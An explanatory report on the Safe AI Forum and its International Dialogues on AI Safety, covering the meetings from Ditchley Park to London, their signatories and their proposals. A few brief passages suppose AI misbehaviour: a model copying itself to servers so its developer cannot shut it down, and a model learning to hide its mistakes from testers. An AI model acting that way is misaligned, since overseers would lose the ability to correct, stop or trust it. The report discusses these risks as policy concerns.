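# The Safe AI Forum and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

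## What are the Safe AI Forum and the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of invitation-only meetings at which senior computer scientists and governance experts, mostly from China, North America and Europe, discuss the most severe risks from artificial intelligence and try to agree on a joint text about them. The first took place in the English countryside in October 2023 and the fifth in London in April 2026. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a small US non-profit, runs the dialogues.

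The risks in question are catastrophes that would affect at least one whole society. FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the first meeting, wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that the meeting's purpose was to prevent worst-case outcomes, up to and including human extinction. The subjects of the five meetings do not include copyright, biased hiring software or lost jobs, which take up much of the public argument about AI.

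Each meeting ends with a consensus statement that participants draft together and sign by name. Chinese hosts and news outlets have also called these statements a "consensus" or a "declaration". Attendees do not have to sign. More than 20 experts attended the first meeting and only some of them signed its statement, according to *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), a news item from Tsinghua AIR, the institute of one of the conveners.

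### How the meetings and the organisation relate

The dialogues predate the Safe AI Forum (SAIF). The press release for the first meeting, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), credits three partners: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley; the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions across political divides; and FAR.AI. It doesn't mention SAIF. Fynn Heide, who later founded SAIF with Conor McGurk and now heads it, is listed as the press contact, with a FAR.AI email address, and as a signatory, with the title of research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The second meeting took place in March 2024. FAR.AI's announcement of it, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names the Safe AI Forum, "a project of FAR.AI", as the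 host.

SAIF was legally a project of FAR.AI, its fiscal sponsor. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives money and carries legal responsibility for a project that is not yet its own charity. A foundation that wanted to fund the Beijing meeting, for example, would have made its grant to FAR.AI, which would have been responsible for how SAIF spent it. FAR.AI always meant the arrangement to be temporary and announced the completed separation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

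SAIF's 501(c)(3) status, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts charities from income tax, made the separation possible and let the organisation take grants directly. The Packard Foundation, a large American grant-maker, records its 2025 and 2026 grants for the dialogues under the name *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, with no sponsor in between. A 501(c)(3) organisation must also file a public yearly return on its income, spending and directors. The longer name is probably the one to look for in tax records, since several unrelated bodies share the initials SAIF.

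The Safe AI Forum calls the dialogues its "flagship program". It also researches AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops. *Safe AI Forum*, a notice to applicants published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the organisation's work as international coordination "with a focus on China and the West" and lists projects that include drafting proposals for agreements between states.

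A consensus statement expresses the views of the people who signed it. SAIF invited them, found the venue and will organise the next meeting. The roles of signatory and organiser overlap somewhat, because Heide signed each of the first three statements and two of SAIF's policy researchers signed the Venice one.

### The four founding conveners

Four scientists called the first meeting:

- Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the Mila research institute, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his part in developing deep learning.
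- Andrew Yao, who won the same award for his work on the theory of computation, is dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of its College of AI, in Beijing.
- Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, founded CHAI and is co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence.
- Ya-Qin Zhang was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

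Two of the four founders work in North America and two at the same university in Beijing, so the group was balanced between China and the West before it invited anyone else. All four were still involved two and a half years later, when they signed the London text, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award and Nobel laureate whose name often comes first in the publicity, was not a founder and joined at the second meeting.

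### Why scientists and not officials

Diplomats call this kind of gathering Track II dialogue, which means talks on an international problem between people who do not represent their governments. At Ditchley Park in October 2023, professors and heads of research groups signed a text in their own names. An official meeting on much the same subject followed within two weeks. On 1 November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as the UK government (2023) set out in its chair's statement. Professors can endorse stronger statements about human extinction than ministers can, because they risk only their own reputations and do not commit a country to a position.

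*International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a type of meeting about catastrophic risks from highly advanced AI whose aims have diverged from those of its makers. The participants include people from American and Chinese institutions, most have a technical background in AI, and none officially represents a government. IDAIS is close to that type, but its London meeting dealt chiefly with people misusing AI rather than with AI that has aims of its own. Some participants also work or have worked in government, though they attend in an unofficial capacity. The signatories of the Venice statement, as listed by IDAIS, include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

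The organisers said at the start that they chose the format to build a shared understanding of the risks and to "inform intergovernmental processes". They released the first statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The plan relied on scientists for technical content and on governments for authority. The two groups overlapped as early as the summit, where the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) named Bengio for an international report on what frontier AI can do and how dangerous it is, which he went on to chair.

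Observers have added other explanations. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay in the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, attributes the dialogues to the rivalry between China and the US-led West, which made talks between the two sides urgent. Meaghan Tobin, a journalist who covers technology in Asia, wrote that the scientists felt an obligation to help contain the technology their own research had produced. The same idea underlies the comparison with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Tobin also quoted Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute and did not take part in the dialogues. He said that AI changes too quickly for a single company or government to work out what to do about it, and that regulating it is unlike regulating a mature technology.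 If he is right, the people who build and study AI have to be involved early, whether or not they feel responsible for it.

Officials also take part, but only later in the meetings. In Beijing, the scientists agreed on their text on the first day and took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. In Venice, policymakers joined for the later part of the programme.

### Three terms that recur in the statements

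Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the term covers very different systems from one meeting to the next. In October 2023 the signatories wrote that frontier systems produced convincing misinformation and might soon help terrorists to develop weapons of mass destruction. According to the April 2026 text, frontier systems had finished in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and had found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and browser. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces that text in full in Chinese and English.

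A red line is something that no AI system should ever do or be able to do. Some red lines concern what a system does by itself, such as copying itself without human involvement. Others concern what it would enable a person to do, such as build a weapon of mass destruction. The 2023 statement already called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a red line. IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their national authorities that a system will not cross one.

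Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Suppose a model has copied itself to servers in several countries. Its developer switches off the original, but the copies keep running, and nobody can retrain them or track them all down. The 2023 signatories asked for shutdown procedures that reach every copy of a system, which this case would require. In misuse, the model does what its user wants, but the user intends harm, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network. The London signatories dealt mainly with misuse and named loss of control among the broader risks still ahead.

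### The five meetings

As of June 2026, Tsinghua University counted five dialogues. The organisers name each one after a city. They named the first, held at Ditchley Park, after Oxford, the nearest city.

| Meeting | Date | Place | Organiser and host partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
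| IDAIS-Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | SAIF, with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Red lines for AI development |
| IDAIS-Venice | 5–8 or 6–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | SAIF, with the Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good; how to enforce the red lines |
| IDAIS-Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | SAIF, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive their developers; alignment and human control |
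| IDAIS-London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society, London | SAIF, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Preventing society-wide harm from AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

The Beijing row is the best supported. FAR.AI and IDAIS agree on it, the newsletter AI Safety in China gives the same dates and partner, and the row's subject matches the formal title of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Shanghai dates come from the organisers. A Chinese news report, Huanqiu's *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (2025), confirms the three hosts and adds that Bengio took part remotely.

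Sources give different dates for the Venice event. FAR.AI, which was still SAIF's sponsor, gave 6–8 September in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The IDAIS website gives 5–8 September, as does Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The Tsinghua item is not independent evidence, because the institute reposted it from a social media account that appears to be SAIF's own. All three accounts describe a three-day event, which fits 6–8 September better. The longer range may include an evening of arrivals, but no source explains the difference.

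Sources make more errors about the first meeting than about the others. The IDAIS website dates it 31 October 2023, the day the statement came out, but CHAI's release of that day places the event "earlier this month", and Tsinghua AIR gives the dates as 18–20 October. SAIF's website at one point listed the meeting under 2024. Noema placed it at Bletchley Park, presumably confusing it with the government summit.

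Most of the host partners have ties to people who already take part in the dialogues. Russell founded CHAI, and Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. BAAI's chairman signed the first statement five months before BAAI co-hosted the second meeting. Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Venice statement ten months before their laboratory became a host. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, signed the Beijing and Venice statements before his institution co-hosted the London meeting. The Ditchley Foundation and the Berggruen Institute have no such earlier tie on record, but both regularly bring people together as part of their work. Meetings between Chinese and Western scientists are presumably much easier to arrange when the hosts know the format and trust the other participants. But because hosts tend to have these ties, a new host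 is only weak evidence that the dialogues have won support beyond their own participants.

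## How did the first dialogue at Ditchley Park come about in 2023?

With no earlier meeting to build on, the first dialogue relied on the reputations of its four conveners and the contacts of three partner organisations. Those organisations describe their roles differently. CHAI called all three partners and credited the four scientists with convening the meeting. FAR.AI wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* that it had "organized and facilitated" the event. The Ditchley Foundation wrote in *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* that it had itself "convened" an international dialogue of experts, notably from the United States and China, in October 2023.

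These accounts are compatible if "convened" has two meanings. The four scientists called the meeting and lent it their reputations, FAR.AI organised it, and Ditchley provided the venue. Ditchley's report doesn't name the dialogue or its conveners, but the month and the nationalities match, and the report lists the event among Ditchley's collaborations. CHAI's role is the least clear. Russell headed CHAI, which published the statement on its website, and Tsinghua AIR gave that site as the statement's official address.

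Ditchley was a slightly odd place for Chinese scientists to meet. Its founders set it up in 1958 for the common benefit of British and American citizens, and it now describes its aim as the renewal of democratic societies and their alliances. In April 2023, six months before the dialogue, it had worked with the US National Security Council to bring experts and investors together to discuss capital controls on investment in Chinese technology. But the foundation was an experienced host, holding ten conferences and about 100 smaller sessions that year.

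Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, two younger organisers who later founded SAIF, did much of the preparation, though there is little record of who did what. FAR.AI later wrote, in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, that it had developed the meeting in collaboration with them. Heide, the press contact, was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. He also co-wrote the IAPS guide to running such dialogues, which came out on the same day as the statement. According to his FAR.AI profile, *Conor McGurk*, McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta that worked on data transparency and academic partnerships, and before that he was a technology consultant at Deloitte.

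A copy of the International Dialogues on AI Safety website labels McGurk a signatory of the Oxford statement, but his name is not among the 19 that CHAI published on the day. The label is probably a mistake, since CHAI's list is older and part of the release itself.

### The weeks before the Bletchley summit

According to Ditchley's annual report, the October meeting was held to "explore understandings and prepare for the Summit". The UK government's summit at Bletchley Park opened twelve days after the scientists left Ditchley and one day after they released their statement on 31 October.

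British politicians were arguing at the time about whether China should attend the summit. *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), a comment from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, describes criticism of the invitation from within Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to ask him to reconsider. The Ditchley meeting brought Chinese and Western scientists together in England while the invitation to Chinese officials was still controversial.

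China did attend. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Xi Jinping had already announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, the day the scientists arrived at Ditchley. It called on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and supported talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. The shared date is presumably a coincidence, but Chinese scientists who warned about loss of control that month were using language close to their government's.

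The published statement probably did not change the Bletchley Declaration, because governments had presumably settled most of that text before 31 October. If the dialogue influenced the declaration, it did so through private contacts in the twelve days between the two meetings.

The short gap between the dialogue and the summit at Bletchley Park may explain why Noema wrongly placed the scientists' meeting there. CHAI's release carries a Ditchley Park dateline, Tsinghua AIR also gives that location, and Ditchley's annual report treats the dialogue and the summit as separate events at separate places. Ditchley Park is a country house in Oxfordshire. Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War, is in neighbouring Buckinghamshire.

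A newspaper article described the signatories as including several Chinese academics who were attending the summit. MR Online attributes the article to the Financial Times, and *The actual statement*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces passages from it. Some of the academics may well have attended, but the public record only partly supports the article's claim. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and GovAI among the organisations that attended, and people from both signed at Ditchley. The list does not name the individuals either organisation sent.

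### What the signatories asked for

The statement runs to fewer than 500 words, most of them addressed to governments. The signatories first wrote that bad actors could already get around the safety filters on existing systems, and that future systems might escape human control. They also warned of a risk that people outside the field hear about less often, that even AI systems that do what their makers intend could destabilise existing institutions or strip them of power. They concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is slightly stronger, stating that AI *will* pose such a risk.

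Nineteen people made the recommendations, none of which had legal force. AGORA's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement* (2023), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists the statement's status as "enacted", but that only makes sense as a filing category.

The signatories wanted governments to require registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. For example, if a company registered a powerful model and let anyone download it, a start-up that trained the model further on its own data and sold the result would also have to register.

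There was good reason to include derivatives, because a registry that held only the original models would miss altered copies. Concordia AI's newsletter summarised an experiment in which researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara retrained several open models on 100 harmful examples, using one hour of computing on a single GPU, the type of chip on which AI models run. The models then produced harmful content but remained largely as useful as before. But read literally, the proposal is very broad, because a person who runs a downloaded model at home is "using" it. The signatories did not say how to measure capability or where to set the threshold.

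In China, registration would have extended an existing system. Concordia AI pointed out that China already had algorithm registration and security reviews, though not ones aimed at the dangers of frontier AI. Under a draft Chinese standard from the same month, companies would test a chatbot's output on 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers would have to pass. Most of the 31 listed security problems concerned matters such as discrimination, commercial violations and content contrary to "socialist core values", so a model could meet the standard and still help somebody make a weapon.

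**Monitoring of data centres.** Registration depends on developers coming forward. Governments can check on those who don't by monitoring large data centres, since training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, and the buildings that house it are difficult to hide. The signatories asked for this monitoring but didn't say how large a data centre would have to be to be monitored, or what governments should look for inside it. In the same sentence, they asked governments to track AI incidents.

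Developers of frontier models would have to let independent auditors examine their models' safety and their information security. Security matters because someone who steals a model can remove even well-tested safeguards. Developers would also give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release.

The request for predictions is clever. Suppose a developer predicts that its new model will fail all 20 tests of whether it can help make a dangerous virus, and the auditors find that it passes six. The authorities learn that the model is dangerous, as they would from an ordinary audit, but they also learn that its developer did not understand what it had built.

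Under the statement, if a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to terminate it and every copy at once, and governments would cooperate to make sure that this remained possible. The statement does not list the red lines; participants in the Beijing meeting drew up a list five months later. It says that developers of the most advanced models should demonstrate to regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems will not cross the lines. In CHAI's release, Russell said that if developers cannot do that, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

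The two language versions also differ here. In the English version, developers should satisfy the regulator, but in the Chinese version they *must* prove their case to get its approval, which comes close to a licensing system. In both versions, the shutdown rule is hard to reconcile with open-source models, because no one can switch off every copy of a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The signatories proposed registering these models but did not propose banning them.

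The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. A hypothetical company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research and development, including $150 million on safety, would have to spend another $850 million on safety to reach a third. If its total budget stayed the same, it would have to cut other spending from $2.85 billion to $2 billion, or by about 30 per cent. If it cut nothing, it would have to raise safety spending to $1.425 billion, half of its other spending, which would bring the total to $4.275 billion.

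Much would then depend on what counts as safety. Suppose another $400 million of the company's research budget goes to content filters for its chatbot. In the English text, the signatories ask for a third to go to "AI safety", so the company could count the filters and fall only $450 million short. In the Chinese text, they ask for a third to go to AI safety *research*, which gives the company a weaker case for counting them. The signatories offered no definition that would settle whether the filters count.

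They also asked government agencies to fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profits "in at least the same proportion", so an agency with $600 million for AI research would set aside at least $200 million.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an article by twenty-four researchers and other thinkers, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, had already made a similar demand for one-third. That third was to cover ethical use as well as safety, so it would have been easier to reach. Concordia AI called a fixed percentage a powerful proposal and expected the Chinese conveners' standing to help the proposal in China.

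The Financial Times article rounded the figure down to 30 per cent, which would save the invented company $100 million a year. It also reported a call for an "international regulatory body". The signatories had asked for a looser "international coordination process" and a global network of institutions for safety research and governance. They didn't say whether the process would have any power over states or companies.

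### Who signed

CHAI's list has 19 names. The table sorts them by the location of each person's stated institution, since the list does not include nationality.

| Location | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Stuart Russell and Dawn Song (Berkeley), Ed Felten (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Max Tegmark (MIT), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) | 6 |
| China | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences), HongJiang Zhang (Beijing Academy of AI) | 4 |
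| United Kingdom | Sana Khareghani (King's College London), Yang-Hui He (London Institute), Elizabeth Seger and Fynn Heide (GovAI) | 4 |
| Canada | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal), Roger Grosse and Gillian Hadfield (Toronto) | 3 |
| Switzerland | Xin Chen (ETH Zurich) | 1 |
| International organisation | Karine Perset (OECD) | 1 |

CHAI listed Perset without an employer, perhaps because she signed in a personal capacity. Her OECD affiliation comes from the later IDAIS website, which also lists her as a professor at MIT. That looks like a copying error, since the wording is identical to part of Hadfield-Menell's entry.

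Twelve of the 19 signatories worked or studied at universities. Three came from research institutes outside universities, three from non-profits and one from an intergovernmental body. Not all were computer scientists. Hadfield held a chair in a law faculty, and Khareghani had run the British government's Office for AI. The signatories asked developers to give up a third of their research budgets, but none signed as an employee of a company that builds frontier models. Ya-Qin Zhang had left Baidu, and Song's company, Oasis Labs, was not a frontier developer.

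The four Chinese signatories were closely connected. All worked in Beijing, and three had ties to Tsinghua, including HongJiang Zhang, who was also a visiting professor at Ya-Qin Zhang's institute. Their decision to sign is still notable. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall and Gordon (2023) quoted Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who said that the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions and demands. He added that he would not be surprised if Chinese academics who made such demands around the time of the summit had cleared them with officials first. That was a guess, and nothing public confirms it for the four who signed at Ditchley. If he was right, their signatures are better evidence of what Beijing was prepared to tolerate than of the scientists' independence.

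Two of the signatories were organisers: Heide and Gleave, who is the founder and chief executive of FAR.AI. Four more were conveners. The other 13, as far as the record shows, came as guests.

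## How are the dialogues run, and what could go wrong with them?

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) publishes what participants agree on at its meetings but very little about how they reach agreement. The meetings last two to four days, and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai the participants also presented their text to officials or other policymakers.

### From invitation to signature

SAIF has not published how it chooses invitees or whether its Chinese host partners propose names, but the hosts are well represented among the signatories. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 names for Beijing, three of them from the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), which co-hosted that meeting. Five of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai held posts at one of the two Chinese hosts.

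On the first day of the Beijing dialogue, participants presented their research agendas in AI safety, discussed possible forms of regulation and finished a statement on red lines. Two dozen people could hardly write such a statement from scratch in a day, so somebody probably brought a draft.

In Venice, the statement grew out of the first day's sessions, which covered early warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and a group of policymakers joined on the second day, and the scientists presented the statement to them. Robinson is among its signatories, so someone who signed a statement endorsed it but may not have helped to write it.

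Not everyone who takes part signs the statement. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee of the 2025 meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not on the list of signatories. He may have declined to sign, or the list may be incomplete. Tsinghua University reports only that scientists and governance experts drafted and signed the London statement over three days.

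The organisers have not disclosed who writes the first draft, how participants settle disputes over wording, or whether one objection is enough to remove a sentence. It is also unclear whether they draft in English or Chinese. SAIF publishes its statements in both languages, and the wording of the two versions can differ. The English version of the Ditchley statement uses "may" where the Chinese uses "will" in describing whether AI will pose an existential risk, so anyone who read only the English agreed to a slightly weaker claim.

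It is also unclear what confidentiality rules the dialogues follow. The organisers publish the signatories' names and a few approving quotations, but no minutes, and their account of the first four meetings mentions no rule about repeating what others said. Concordia AI was more explicit about a closed workshop on AI safety testing that it co-hosted in Singapore in December 2024, with over 20 participants. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Concordia AI published a summary with a warning that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. IDAIS asks more of its participants, who put their names to the whole text of a statement.

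The mix of signatories has shifted towards people who work on governance. Judging by their stated posts, 14 of the 19 Ditchley signatories were scientists or technical researchers, compared with roughly half of the 31 in Venice. The Venice signatories also included a standards official and the head of a foreign policy think tank.

### The 2023 guide for organisers

Much more is public about how one of the organisers thought such meetings should work. Oliver Guest and Michael Aird of IAPS wrote its October 2023 guide with Fynn Heide, who went on to run IDAIS as head of SAIF. The guide does not mention the Ditchley meeting, though Heide signed that meeting's statement. It is not an independent standard for judging IDAIS, because where its advice matches the meetings, it may partly describe what Heide had just helped to organise.

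Guest, Aird and Heide hoped that dialogues would improve influential people's understanding of AI risk and help lead to closer cooperation, such as treaties. Little had been written about such meetings, so they looked for comparable past events. They relied most on the Pugwash conferences, which scholars credit with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But Chinese scientists took little part in Pugwash.

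The other historical case was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. The US National Institutes of Health adopted the conference's recommendations. But Asilomar is a weak guide to talks between rivals, because only 12 of its 139 participants came from countries that were not American allies. The paper also used a series of workshops on AI ethics, begun in 2019, that included people from Eastern and Western countries but did not focus on catastrophe.

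They supplemented these cases with their own judgement and two handbooks on Track II diplomacy. The handbooks deal mainly with violent conflict, often between groups inside one country. The authors admitted that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues, and they had not searched for cases systematically. None of this evidence comes from testing one way of running a meeting against another, so the recommendations are best read as informed opinion.

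Most of the advice concerns trust. Guest and his co-authors wanted participants to investigate problems together rather than bargain, and thought this was easier with technical questions because they more often have a right answer. They also thought meals and excursions would help. Participants should also know how little influence some of the others have. If a scientist at a company argues for outside testing and the company then releases an untested model, the other participants may feel deceived unless they understood from the start that she could not make that decision.

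The source of funding can also damage trust. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as sympathetic to communism. The paper therefore advises organisers to find funders without strong ties to a political party or to hawkish or dovish positions on the other countries taking part.

They thought a facilitator could do more than keep time, such as supply research findings, point out that two people are using a word differently, or comment on how the talks are going. They took an example from Peter Jones, who wrote one of the handbooks. Two groups each believed that their own side's politics were messy and the other side's orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out. The authors also suggested handing a question to a smaller group when a large one is stuck.

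They also proposed subjects for discussion, mainly a plan to license the training of the most advanced models, test those models for dangerous abilities before release, and track large concentrations of computing power. The Ditchley signatories similarly called for registration, independent audits and monitoring of large data centres. The authors cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that leading developers should commission outside audits, among other measures. The survey seemed to cover only Western experts, and the authors suggested that dialogues could show whether Chinese experts agreed. The Ditchley statement partly answers that question, since its four Chinese signatories also called for audits.

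Guest, Aird and Heide warned of three ways in which a dialogue could do harm:

- **It could make powerful AI more attractive.** To argue that AI could cause a catastrophe, one has to argue that it could be very powerful, and some listeners will conclude that their own side needs it first. The authors had seen people react this way repeatedly. They advised facilitators to keep the talk on safety and to spend little time on military uses.
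- **It could discredit the people who attend.** Critics at home may accuse them of dealing with an adversary, and officials may think that they are conducting foreign policy without permission. Several Pugwash scientists suffered for their involvement, and the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. The suggested protections were to invite people from other countries, include both hawks and doves, and make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves.
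- **It could spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems.** Organisers could forbid participants to share such details, choose people likely to obey, and keep discussion at the level of concepts.

The authors thought a meeting was worthwhile if its likely benefits outweighed these risks, even if organisers had not eliminated them.

### How the meetings compare with the advice

| Advice in the guide | What the meetings visibly did | Match |
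|---|---|---|
| Keep private who said what | The statements attribute no view to an individual; SAIF has published no rule | Probable |
| Consider naming only some attendees | SAIF names signatories; more than 20 experts attended at Ditchley and 19 people signed | Yes |
| Consider publishing a summary | Participants issued a signed statement each time | Yes, and more |
| Invite people from third countries | Signatories came from Canada, Britain, Switzerland, Singapore and Ireland, among others | Yes |
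| Balance new and returning participants | New signatories: 13 of 24 in Beijing, 15 of 31 in Venice, 11 of 32 in Shanghai | Yes |
| Invite mainly technical people | A large majority at Ditchley, about half in Venice | Less over time |
| Meet on neutral ground | Two meetings in England, two in China, one in Italy | No |
| Reduce language barriers | Statements appear in English and Chinese; the use of interpreters or glossaries is not public | Partial |
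| Avoid dwelling on military uses | The Beijing red lines cover weapons and cyberattacks; London dealt with cyber and biological attacks | No |
| Use non-partisan funders | The Packard Foundation is one funder; the meetings themselves reveal nothing about funding | Cannot be judged here |
| Use small working groups, social events and skilled facilitators | Not public | No comparison possible |
| Forbid the sharing of technical details | Not public | No comparison possible |

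The biggest difference is the signed statement. Guest and his co-authors expected most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions afterwards. They treated a public summary as optional and suggested it could list remaining disagreements. IDAIS participants must agree on every sentence they publish, which is closer to the bargaining the guide advised against. A signed statement attracts more attention, but it probably leaves out whatever the participants disagreed about.

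The guide suggested Singapore or Switzerland as neutral places where people might speak more freely. IDAIS has used neither. It has alternated between Europe and China, which shares the advantage of hosting but usually makes some participants guests on the other side's ground. No meeting has taken place in the United States. The organisers have not said why, but visa problems, which kept some scientists away from Pugwash, may be a reason.

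The authors wanted to avoid military topics because people tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose. The London meeting departed more clearly from that preference than from the reason behind it. According to Tsinghua AIR, the London signatories warned that non-state groups with limited skills could acquire some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. This threatens both China and the United States, so the usual reason for avoiding the subject applies less.

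A stable core of signatories has formed. Yao, Bengio, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Heide signed all of the first four statements, and the share of newcomers fell from just over half in Beijing to about a third in Shanghai. Familiarity makes it easier to talk frankly, but it also means that the later statements partly record the same people agreeing again.

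Some of the signatories are SAIF's own staff, including four of the 31 in Venice. The guide allows facilitators to hold views as long as they are open about their motives and treat everyone fairly. The organisers do not hide their views, but it is unclear whether the staff who sign also chair the discussions.

### The risk of passing on technical knowledge

People who are wary of contact with China have broader objections, which apply to many talks besides IDAIS. One is that Western scientists will give away useful knowledge. For example, an American researcher might explain how a model learned to hide its mistakes from its testers. To do that, she would have to describe how her laboratory trained the model, and a Chinese colleague would go home with a working training method.

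Guest, Aird and Heide took this possibility seriously because safety and capabilities research overlap so much. Faster progress would leave less time to make systems safe, and if more organisations could build the most advanced systems, getting them all to agree on precautions would be harder. Employers who feared leaks might also stop their staff from attending.

The suspicion has grown since 2023. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the charge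 groundless.

The best reply is that a dialogue adds very little to existing channels. A researcher who wants to share a method can publish it or present it at a conference, and one who thinks sharing is wrong or has a commercial secret to protect will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. Guest and his co-authors expected participants from rival countries to be especially careful. Distillation does not depend on such meetings either, because a company needs only a model's answers, which it can get by using the model. No signatory of the first four IDAIS statements listed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba as an employer.

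The reply does not cover everything, because a participant might be willing to discuss an unpublished result, as the guide acknowledges. The guide suggests leaving out people who work directly on the most advanced systems unless their presence is particularly valuable. No employee of a frontier developer signed at Ditchley, but the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of the American company Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun also signed in Shanghai. SAIF had a good reason to invite them, since they can change what their companies do. But their presence makes a rule against sharing technical details more important, and outsiders cannot tell whether there is one.

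### Whether Chinese participants can speak freely

A second worry is that Chinese scientists can say only what their government permits, so Western participants mistake an official line for a personal opinion. Guest, Aird and Heide accepted much of this. They expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average than Americans do, and thought this might limit what they could say. Their example was BAAI, which co-hosted the second dialogue in March 2024. They described it as a quasi-government organisation with funding from the central government and the city of Beijing.

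Some individual signatories have close ties as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Fu Ying as a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Both signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, also signed in Shanghai.

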